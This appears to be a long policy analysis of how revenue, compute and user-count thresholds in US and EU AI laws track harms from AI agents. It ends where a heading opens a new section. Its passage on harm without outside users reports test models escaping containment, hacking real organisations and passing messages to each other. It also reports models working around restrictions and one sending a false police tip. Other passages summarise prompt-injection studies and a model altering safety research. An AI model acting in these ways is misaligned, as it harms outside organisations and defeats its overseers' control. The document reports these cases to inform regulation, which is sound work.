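The following developers are invented, and each has trained a model above 10^26 operations. The figures for the conglomerate cover the whole group.

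| | Revenue, last calendar year | Revenue, 36 months | Development spending, 36 months | $500 million test | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Established laboratory** | $12 billion | $18 billion | $25 billion | Heavier duties | Very large |
| **Laboratory without revenue** | $0 | $0 | $4 billion | Lighter duties | Lowest tier |
| **Open-weight developer** | $80 million | $150 million | $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Large |
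| **Conglomerate with a small AI unit** | $90 billion | $260 billion | $600 million | Heavier duties | Lowest tier |

The two laws give the same result for the established laboratory, as almost any sensible test would. They differ on the open-weight developer, which the FRONTIER Act treats as large because of its spending, and on the conglomerate, which has huge revenue but a modest AI programme. The FRONTIER Act's result seems better in both cases.

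The laboratory without revenue has spent four times the amount required for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but it falls outside that tier because the Act also requires more than $50 million in revenue. A contract worth $1.4 million a month would be enough to bring it in. Interest on its savings might also be enough, since $2 billion in the bank at 4% earns $80 million a year, but the bill does not define gross revenue and accountants would not normally include interest. The revenue condition does little for small firms, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not small. Congress could include such laboratories by removing the revenue condition or by placing companies in the large tier if they meet either threshold.

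The conglomerate's result also depends on what the rest of the group spends. If the group spent another $500 million on self-driving cars or warehouse robots, its total would reach $1.1 billion and the small unit would move into the large tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower definition of spending would avoid this.

Changes in how people use the models would not affect a developer's duties under either law. Suppose the open-weight developer stops its research while the number of companies running its model doubles. Its total development spending over the previous 36 months would fall each month until it dropped below $1 billion. The developer would then have fewer duties, even though exposure to its model had grown.

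### Whether developers would stay below a threshold

Companies sometimes keep themselves below a size threshold. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules began to apply when a firm reached 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

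Some of the gap may have existed only in the reported figures. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues compared different records of the same firms in a 2022 note for the Institut des Politiques Publiques, a French research institute, and found that many firms under-reported how many staff they had. Revenue thresholds have a similar effect. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found in *Under the Radar* (2018) that Spanish firms clustered just below €6 million in reported revenue, the level at which a special tax unit started monitoring them.

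These studies are a poor guide to the behaviour of a fast-growing laboratory. A French firm could stay at 49 employees for years and lose little, but a laboratory that expects its revenue to rise from $400 million to $1.2 billion would have to give up $700 million in sales to avoid exceeding California's threshold. SB 53's fines are at most $1 million per violation, and writing a safety framework costs far less than the lost sales, so deliberately limiting growth would make no sense.

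Developers with slower growth have more reason to try to stay below a threshold. An open-weight company with revenue of $490 million could delay a contract until January, or report only its own share of sales made through a cloud company. Under the FRONTIER Act, a laboratory near $1 billion in spending could postpone buying computing power. Developers would have more reason to delay if crossing the threshold meant annual audits and licences than if it meant having to publish documents.

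The compute threshold is probably the easiest to avoid. A developer can plan a training run of 9.5 × 10^25 operations, 5% below the threshold, and lose very little performance, and outsiders would struggle to notice. The developer would then not count as a frontier developer under the state laws or the July bill, whatever it earned or spent.

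## Which harms from AI agents grow with use

A size threshold is a good guide to danger only if harm increases with size. Some harms from AI agents grow in proportion to the number of users. Others depend on whether the users include even one dangerous person, or on whether they all rely on the same flawed component. Some happen inside the developer's organisation, before anyone else has access to the model.

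### Everyday errors

Most mistakes by agents are small. An agent books the wrong flight, pays an invoice twice or overwrites a file. The expected harm over a given period is:

expected harm = users × actions per user × failure rate × cost per failure

If 10,000 users each have agents perform 200 actions a month, the agents perform 2 million actions in total. If one action in 10,000 goes wrong, there are 200 failures a month, which cost $10,000 at $50 each. With 20,000 users, the failures cost $20,000.

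A user count measures only one of the four factors. A single company whose agents perform 2 million actions a month causes the same expected harm as those 10,000 users, but counts as one registered business user. Use can also grow faster than reliability. If the failure rate halves while each user's agents do ten times as much, expected harm increases fivefold.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 0.1% chance of an error, a 50-step task has about a 4.9% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999^50). If the agent notices and corrects some of these errors, fewer than 4.9% of such tasks will end badly.

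The cost per failure is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because rare failures can dominate the average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 failures cost $50 each and the other, a deleted customer database, costs $1 million. The average is then about $1,050, and the deleted database accounts for more than 95% of it. To estimate that average, a regulator would need to know what the agents can access, which user counts and revenue figures do not show.

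### One dangerous user

If a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, it takes only one user who wants to do so for the model to contribute to harm. If each of n users independently has a chance q of wanting this, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Users | q = one in a million | q = one in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| **100,000** | 9.5% | 1.0% |
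| **1 million** | 63% | 9.5% |
| **10 million** | over 99.9% | 63% |

The chance that a model has at least one dangerous user grows almost in proportion to its number of users at first, then levels off as it approaches 100%. If one user in a million is dangerous, a model with 50 million users and one with 500 million are both almost certain to have at least one. The larger model will have about 500 dangerous users and the smaller about 50, which matters if each might succeed, but a threshold based on user count can no longer separate a safe model from an unsafe one. The model's capabilities and the effectiveness of its safeguards matter more.

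The last column could represent the same product with better safeguards. If identity checks, refusals and monitoring stop nine out of ten dangerous users, the risk falls as much as it would if the product had a tenth as many users.

The EU counts each business as one user, which understates some of this risk. Ten thousand business users with 100 employees each are a million people, so the chance is 63% rather than the 1% calculated for 10,000 users.

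A larger problem is that q differs between models. Someone planning an attack will look for a capable model with weak safeguards, perhaps an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. If one in 10,000 of that model's users is dangerous, 10,000 users are enough for a 63% chance, the same as for a mainstream model with a million users. Also, once someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, many more users can cause harm, and the risks from each user are no longer independent, as the calculation assumes.

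### Failures that many users share

If 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a year, the expected number of failures is 100. If the failures are unrelated, the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If every failure would come from one flaw that all the firms share, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that no firm fails and a 1% chance that all 10,000 fail together.

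Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let N be the number of firms, p each firm's chance of failure, and ρ the correlation between any two firms' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the firms always fail together. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically strays from its average, is:

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

With 10,000 firms and a 1% failure rate, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 10 if the failures are unrelated. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 100, and a correlation of 1 raises it to about 995. Even a weak correlation therefore makes years with very many failures much more likely.

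Insurers, repair firms and backup suppliers can probably handle a hundred unrelated failures a year, or about two a week. They could not handle 10,000 in one day, and many of them might be using the same agent themselves. The damage can therefore rise faster than the number of firms that use the agent.

A model's number of users shows roughly how many firms could fail together, but not how likely that is. It can also understate this figure when several models share a flaw. If five models have 2,000 business users each, none comes near the EU's threshold, but a flaw in all five would affect 10,000 firms.

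#### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

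Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A firm that uses a second developer's model to check the first may therefore catch fewer mistakes than it hopes.

These results come mostly from test questions, and the models are now old. An agent's mistakes also depend on its tools, its instructions and the company's systems, which vary more than a fixed set of questions does. The 60% figure is evidence that failures are not independent, but it cannot serve as ρ in the formula.

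#### Attacks through text that agents read

An attacker can cause the same failure in many agents by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document. An agent that reads the text may follow the instructions as if they came from its user, a weakness known as prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account with the developer, and thousands of agents may read the same page.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email, booking travel and making bank payments, and on 629 security cases in which the data contains an attack. The attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a separate attack detector reduced the success rate to 8%.

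*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded, for example by getting an agent to reveal private data or carry out a forbidden payment. Most agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked against one model often worked against others, and larger or more capable models were not reliably more resistant.

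The 8% success rate is an average over many different attacks. If 10,000 firms' agents read the same poisoned page, using the same model and settings, they would probably respond alike. Often almost none or almost all of them would obey at about the same time, rather than the 800 that the average implies. Developers have trained later models to resist these attacks, and current success rates may be lower. A lower rate makes a shared failure less likely, but a failure that did happen would affect just as many firms.

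### Harm without outside users

When a developer runs agents internally, the expected number of incidents depends on how many runs there are and how often one goes wrong, even if the model has no customers.

The clearest case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model with no customers and no revenue, and the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have.

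OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A team at the company noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the alert that led to a full investigation came only on 19 July. The agents' failures were also linked. Agents meant to work separately found ways to exchange messages, and some took up goals that other agents had left for them. Multiplying the number of runs by an average failure rate would not have predicted this, because one agent's discovery helped many others.

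The incident led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, of which six led to unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

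At a rate of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, 10 million runs would produce about 425 such cases. But the six runs were not independent, since four affected the same organisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside company. These incidents are better evidence of how far one configuration error can spread than of a general failure rate.

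Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. During tests and internal work, its models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In most cases, a model that could not complete a task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

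The people these incidents affected were not necessarily users of the models. A third company, Meta, also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

An agent can also do damage inside an organisation without breaking into anything. In one of its risk reports, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. The danger depends on the model's permissions and who checks its work, so it would be just as serious if the model's only customer were a power company.

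### How the size tests fit these harms

| Harm | What makes it larger | EU count of business users | US states' revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyday errors** | More actions, more failures, higher costs | Rough guide | Rough guide, if the revenue comes from AI |
| **One dangerous user** | Capability, weak safeguards, more people | Poor guide for popular models | Poor guide |
| **Shared failure** | More firms relying on the same component | Rough guide to its size, not its likelihood | Poor guide |
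| **Harm without outside users** | More internal runs, wider access, weak containment | No guide | Poor guide |

The California and New York laws address catastrophes and hardly cover everyday errors. Twenty million failures a year at $50 each cost $1 billion, but California's definition of catastrophic risk requires that much damage from a single incident. A shared failure, an attack by one user or an escape from a laboratory could each be large enough.

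Revenue is only weakly related to any of these. A company with high sales probably has many customers who could fail together, and it can afford to run more agents internally. The revenue test would not have exempted OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, the developers in the 2026 incidents. But a laboratory with no sales that ran the same tests with the same kind of model would have only the lighter duties, even though all of its risk would come from internal use.

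The compute test is more useful here because it does not depend on customers. But it is unclear whether California's law would require a developer to report an escape like OpenAI's. Nobody died, and the category for models that deceive their developers excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that exclusion covers a hacking test that unexpectedly led to attacks on real companies.

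After the July incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the federal FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A containment duty would address the risk more directly than any measure of size.

The EU's criterion of reach is better suited to harms that add up across many users. Everyday errors are one example, although the Joint Research Centre study by Röttger and colleagues focused mainly on biased chatbots that gradually change what people believe. Their argument holds only if each user's beliefs shift a little and the shifts go in the same direction. A recent experiment measured how much individual users' beliefs shift.

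### Whether small effects on opinion add up

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

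After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to a persuasive conversation, whereas chatbot users can choose not to have one.

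An earlier paper by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, helps explain the gap by separating two steps in persuasion, receiving a political message and then accepting it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever receive one. A user count measures how many people a model could influence, including those who never ask about politics.

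#### What one percentage point means across millions of people

The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each participant believed. If a real chatbot did this to everyone, the changes in opinion would partly cancel out, because supporters of a policy would move one way and opponents the other. A biased model argues for one side, so it can convert only the people who disagree with that side.

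Suppose 10 million people use such a model and half of them disagree with its bias. If the model converts 1% of that half, 50,000 people change sides. In a country with 50 million voters, that is 0.1% of the electorate and changes the gap between the two sides by 0.2 percentage points. Very few national votes are that close. With 10,000 users, the same calculation gives 50 people.

For this kind of harm, the threshold in the millions that Röttger and colleagues suggest therefore makes much more sense than one in the thousands. The experiment does not refute their argument that small effects can add up, but it suggests the total is modest even for a very popular chatbot.

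The estimate is also uncertain. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow this margin, but the true effect could still be zero or a few times larger than 0.034. The experiment covered one policy over eight weeks, so it does not show whether years of use would have a larger effect.

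Some evidence suggests that persuasion fades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that conversations with AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, only 1.9 points remained. The human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Unlike a single conversation, a chatbot that people use every day could renew its influence.

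Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects in these studies have not appeared in real politics, although every campaign has access to the technology. This is good evidence against large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, since an ordinary opinion poll with a three-point margin of error could not detect a shift of 0.1%.

Several chatbots might also share a bias, just as the models Kim and colleagues compared gave the same wrong answers. Their combined effect would then depend on how many people use any of them, but the EU's criterion applies to each model separately.

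#### Advice and decisions at work

People may resist arguments about politics but still let an AI agent make decisions on which they have no firm opinion. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The participants had two defensible options at each of four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation. They did not know that a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour.

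The participants went along with the agent on the four analytical choices 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's random preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When the participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

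Fifty people is a small sample, and both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the coin flips varied the agents' preferences between participants, while a commercial model would probably favour the same option at every company that used it. If that option were wrong, thousands of analysts could make the same error, and human review would catch far fewer of those errors than one might expect.

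Ordinary advice can have a similar effect. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. Spending less may be sensible for one family, but if tens of millions of families followed the same advice in the same month, shops across the country would lose sales.

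## What user counts and revenue show about agents in use

Since late 2025, AI companies have published enough data on their agents to compare user counts and revenue with the work the agents do. Outsiders can rarely check these data, because each company chooses what to measure and which customers to include. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. The filing is more reliable than a blog post because American securities law penalises false statements in it, but its 2026 figures are unaudited.

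### A few accounts do most of the work

The most detailed figures concern Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in the four weeks before 11 June 2026 by counting each product's users and output tokens. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two as contractors.

| | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
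|---|---|---|
| **Individual accounts** | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| **Organisations' accounts** | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| **OpenAI's own staff** | Almost all | 99.8% |

These figures imply that, among individual accounts, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average active user did with ChatGPT. For organisations, the ratio is about ten.

Use is just as uneven within a single profession. The average engineer at the organisations in the study generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens, because its heaviest users also generated far more text than their colleagues. Running time varies too. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had agents working for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was recently about 71 hours, which requires several agents running at once.

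User counts also don't measure increased use by existing users. The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. But the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. A user count would reflect neither increase. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of active users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread.

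Output tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, because a long report uses thousands while a command that deletes a database uses a handful. OpenAI's staff face no limits on use and are unusually keen on the product, so their use may show where other organisations are heading but not where they are now.

Anthropic's customers are even more unequal in what they spend. As of 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had each brought in more than $10 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investor-research firm, attributes 74% of revenue to those 11,900 customers. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

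Customers in the first group spent about $2.2 million each on average, and those in the second about $230, roughly the price of a $20-a-month subscription for a year. The 11,900 large customers account for three-quarters of the revenue of one of the world's largest AI companies, but if all of them were in the EU, they would exceed the AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users by only 1,900.

Less is known about agents that ordinary people use in a web browser. In 2025 Yang and colleagues studied the browser agent of the search company Perplexity, using the company's own data. Johnston and colleagues describe the agent's early use as broad, covering work, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools made for agents, people in knowledge-intensive occupations used the Perplexity agent most. The existing evidence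 comes mainly from American platforms, according to the same study, and may not reflect use on other platforms, particularly Chinese ones.

### A chat service and an agent service compared

A service's user count can differ widely from its level of activity, as two hypothetical services illustrate. One is a chatbot that only answers questions, and the other supplies agents that work in companies' software.

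| | Chat service | Agent service |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers** | 1 million people | 200 firms |
| **Agents** | None | 500 per firm, 100,000 in total |
| **Daily use** | 5 messages per person | 400 actions per agent |
| **Daily total** | 5 million messages, no actions | 40 million actions |

The agent service has 2% of the business users needed for the AI Act's presumption of high impact. The chat service would meet that threshold if 12,000 of its EU users were self-employed people with business accounts. The Joint Research Centre's method, which counts people and API accounts, would also rank the chat service far above the agent service.

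That ranking is right for a harm such as political bias, which spreads through conversation, but backwards for mistaken payments, deleted files or attacks through poisoned web pages, because the chat service takes no actions. If one in a million of the agent service's actions went wrong, there would be 40 incidents a day.

### Work with no person present

Whether a person could stop such an error depends on how customers supervise their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the largest published attempt to find out, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. A tool call is a single request by a model to do something with software, such as run a program or send a message. Anthropic's model Claude judged each call from the surrounding text.

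By Claude's assessment, a human was involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Human involvement fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls in the simplest tasks to 67% in the most complex.

If the agent service in the example matched the overall averages, its agents would take 10.8 million actions a day without human involvement and 320,000 that nobody could undo. A regulator could not guess either number from the service's count of 200 customers alone.

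The true share of unsupervised calls may be higher than 27%, because the researchers found that Claude sometimes judged a human to be involved when none was. When it judged that no human was involved, it was nearly always right. However, a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic cannot see. Some of the riskiest actions also appeared to be security tests rather than real work.

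The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many calls in a row, so it describes the volume of activity better than the variety of agents. To protect privacy, the analysis leaves out groups of tasks that only a few customers perform, so the published groups would not include a single electricity company's unusual and dangerous use of an agent.

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give a fuller view of supervision because the company can follow each session from start to finish. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead, a change that user counts don't measure.

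The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Both studies cover interactive sessions, in which a person starts the work and can respond. OpenAI's figures on running time likewise exclude agents that a script starts automatically, so the least published data exists for the agents that need the least human involvement.

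Some consumer agents also work with little supervision. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once a user starts it, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). The websites these agents visit cannot always count them either. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

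Supervision may become harder as agents take on longer work. According to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), Anthropic's filing is where the company describes a future with millions of autonomous collaborators on assignments that last for weeks, and warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up.

### The growth of agent traffic

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to more than 400 models from different developers, so it can compare traffic across the industry. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about two quadrillion tokens of OpenRouter's paid traffic, classing tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to an outside tool.

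| | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| **September 2025** | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| **March 2026** | 76.9 | 38.9 | 50.6% |
| **September 2026 (27 days)** | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

In the year to September 2026, agentic traffic on OpenRouter grew about 200-fold, while other traffic grew less than sixfold. OpenRouter handled more tokens in May 2026 alone than the 100 trillion covered by *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of the platform.

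Borri and colleagues estimate that their data cover about 2% of the tokens used worldwide. OpenRouter's customers choose their models and pay for each request, which suits software developers better than people who want a ready-made chatbot. The agentic share is therefore probably lower elsewhere. In OpenAI's June data, only 21.9% of exchanges on ChatGPT involved a tool. The definition is also broad, since a chatbot makes a tool call when it looks up the weather.

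In a separate sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, the average agent request used 48,282 tokens and the average coding request used 61,007, compared with 9,477 for other kinds of work.

Some of this growth is existing work that has moved out of chat apps. Anthropic (2026) found in its March 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, that coding was still moving from its chat app to more automated work through the API. If thirty programmers at a firm stop asking a chatbot for help and the firm instead runs agents through one API account, its user count falls from thirty to one, even though its activity may rise tenfold.

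### Agents behind resellers

The Economic Index samples conversations in Claude's own apps and requests sent directly to Anthropic's API. It leaves out customers who get Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which is a large omission. Sales through Amazon and Google made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese news report based on a draft IPO filing that Reuters obtained. Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

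These percentages measure money, and nobody has published the share of agent activity that goes through the cloud companies. If that share is similar, studies of Anthropic's own API miss about half of what business customers do with Claude.

Software companies that build their own products on a model form a second, less visible layer of resellers. Anthropic's five largest customers, which Sacra does not name, supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or some $8 billion. If even one resells its access, many businesses could depend on Claude through a single account.

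A developer's user count can also miss many people who use its models through consulting firms. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and PwC includes it in its work for clients. Resellers can switch models quickly. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. Spellbook's switch would hardly change either developer's count of accounts, although much of its customers' work had moved from one company's models to the other's.

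The developer of an open-weight model may get neither the customers nor the revenue from its use. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and American hosting companies such as Fireworks sell access to the newer Kimi K3. A programmer who runs a Composer agent all day is Cursor's customer, and Moonshot's own accounts don't record what the programmer does.

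Resellers also complicate the revenue test. Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about 16 cents of every dollar of sales through their clouds in 2025, or $351 million. Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the 16 cents as a cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it because it is the principal seller.

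This choice can decide which duties apply to a developer near the $500 million threshold. A developer with $540 million in sales, half of them through cloud companies at the same 16% fee, is a large frontier developer if the full price counts as revenue, but has the lighter duties if only the roughly $497 million it keeps counts.

### Where revenue follows activity

When customers pay for use, revenue reflects how much work agents do better than a user count does. A customer who runs twice as many agents, or gives each one twice as much work, pays roughly twice as much. Sacra reports that usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026.

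Anthropic's figure for net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the same customers had spent a year earlier. A regulator counting only customers would have missed that increase.

Revenue would also rank the two invented services better than user counts do, because it puts the agent service first, which fits that service's 40 million daily actions. If each action takes one request of the average size that Borri and colleagues found, the 200 firms using the agent service would use about 705 trillion tokens a year and pay $705 million at $1 per million tokens. The chat service would earn $240 million a year if all of its million users paid $20 a month, and only $12 million if 5% of them did.

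Revenue still tracks activity only loosely. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, but its cost of serving customers' tokens was only 2.35 times as high, according to figures in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). More efficient computing, higher prices and a shift to more expensive models could all have contributed to the gap. Outsiders can't tell from these two figures how much more work Claude did.

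Revenue also does not distinguish harmless customers from dangerous ones. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is at least three times the threshold for a whole company. Many of these violations may have been commercial and posed no danger to anyone, but a revenue total would not separate them from dangerous ones.

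A single threshold also discards most of the information in a revenue figure. Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $500 million every three days. Its revenue could double or halve without affecting its duties in California or New York.

### What $500 million buys

The number of tokens that customers get for $500 million depends on the price.

| Average price per million tokens | Tokens for $500 million | Agent requests of 48,282 tokens |
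|---|---|---|
| **$10** | 50 trillion | About 1 billion |
| **$1** | 500 trillion | About 10 billion |

After a tenfold fall in prices, a developer therefore has to handle ten times as much activity to reach the threshold. The 500 trillion tokens are slightly more than OpenRouter handled in the first 27 days of September 2026. At $1 per million tokens, the firms using the invented agent service pay $705 million a year, which is enough to make the model's developer a large developer if it has trained a frontier model. At 50 cents they pay $352 million. If the developer has no other revenue, it has the lighter duties, although the agents still take 40 million actions a day.

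Prices for models of a given class have fallen quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1. According to Sacra, its more capable Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20, which is 73% less. OpenAI has also cut its API prices aggressively. Kahn notes that Anthropic lists being forced to reduce token prices as a risk in its filing.

The average price customers pay falls more slowly, because many of them move to better models. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50, two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5. Price cuts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned in the third. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the price of the same quality of work will fall tenfold over several years, but not that a leading developer's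 average price will fall that much from one year to the next.

The price per token also depends on how an agent works. At each step, an agent usually sends the model everything that has happened so far, and the developer stores this text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out research, reports that most of the tokens an agent uses are stored ones, which cost about a tenth as much as new ones.

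Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a discount for stored input. An agent that used it to process 9 million stored tokens, 900,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $4.60. Without the discount, the same 10 million tokens would cost $20.80. Two developers with equal revenue and list prices could therefore differ more than fourfold in the number of tokens their models handle.

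### Subscriptions, free plans and bundles

The remaining 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions. A Max subscription costs $100 or $200 a month and includes a large allowance of use. A subscriber who runs agents up to the limit pays the same as one on the same plan who leaves the account idle. Subscription revenue is therefore much like a count of subscribers, except that heavier users count a few times over if they choose a more expensive plan.

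Revenue may not reflect how much people use agents on free plans. OpenAI opened Codex to people on its free plan, and the company had more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users in August 2026. If just 1% of them each used a free agent that took ten actions a day, the agents would take 100 million actions a day without adding to revenue, except perhaps through advertising.

When agents are sold in a bundle, nobody can tell how much of the revenue comes from them. Google, for example, can build its Gemini models into Search, Android and its office software. If a company pays one price for email, storage and an agent, Google's accountants could divide that price among them in several defensible ways. How they divide it does not affect Google's status under the state laws, which count all of its revenue, but the uncertainty makes the revenue figure useless for estimating how many agents are at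 work.

Developers also earn no revenue from agents they use internally. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 of its agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological data, and had helped to identify an enzyme system whose function researchers are still investigating. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest list price for Fable 5.1, those tokens would have cost an outside customer only $10,500.

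### Anthropic in 2025

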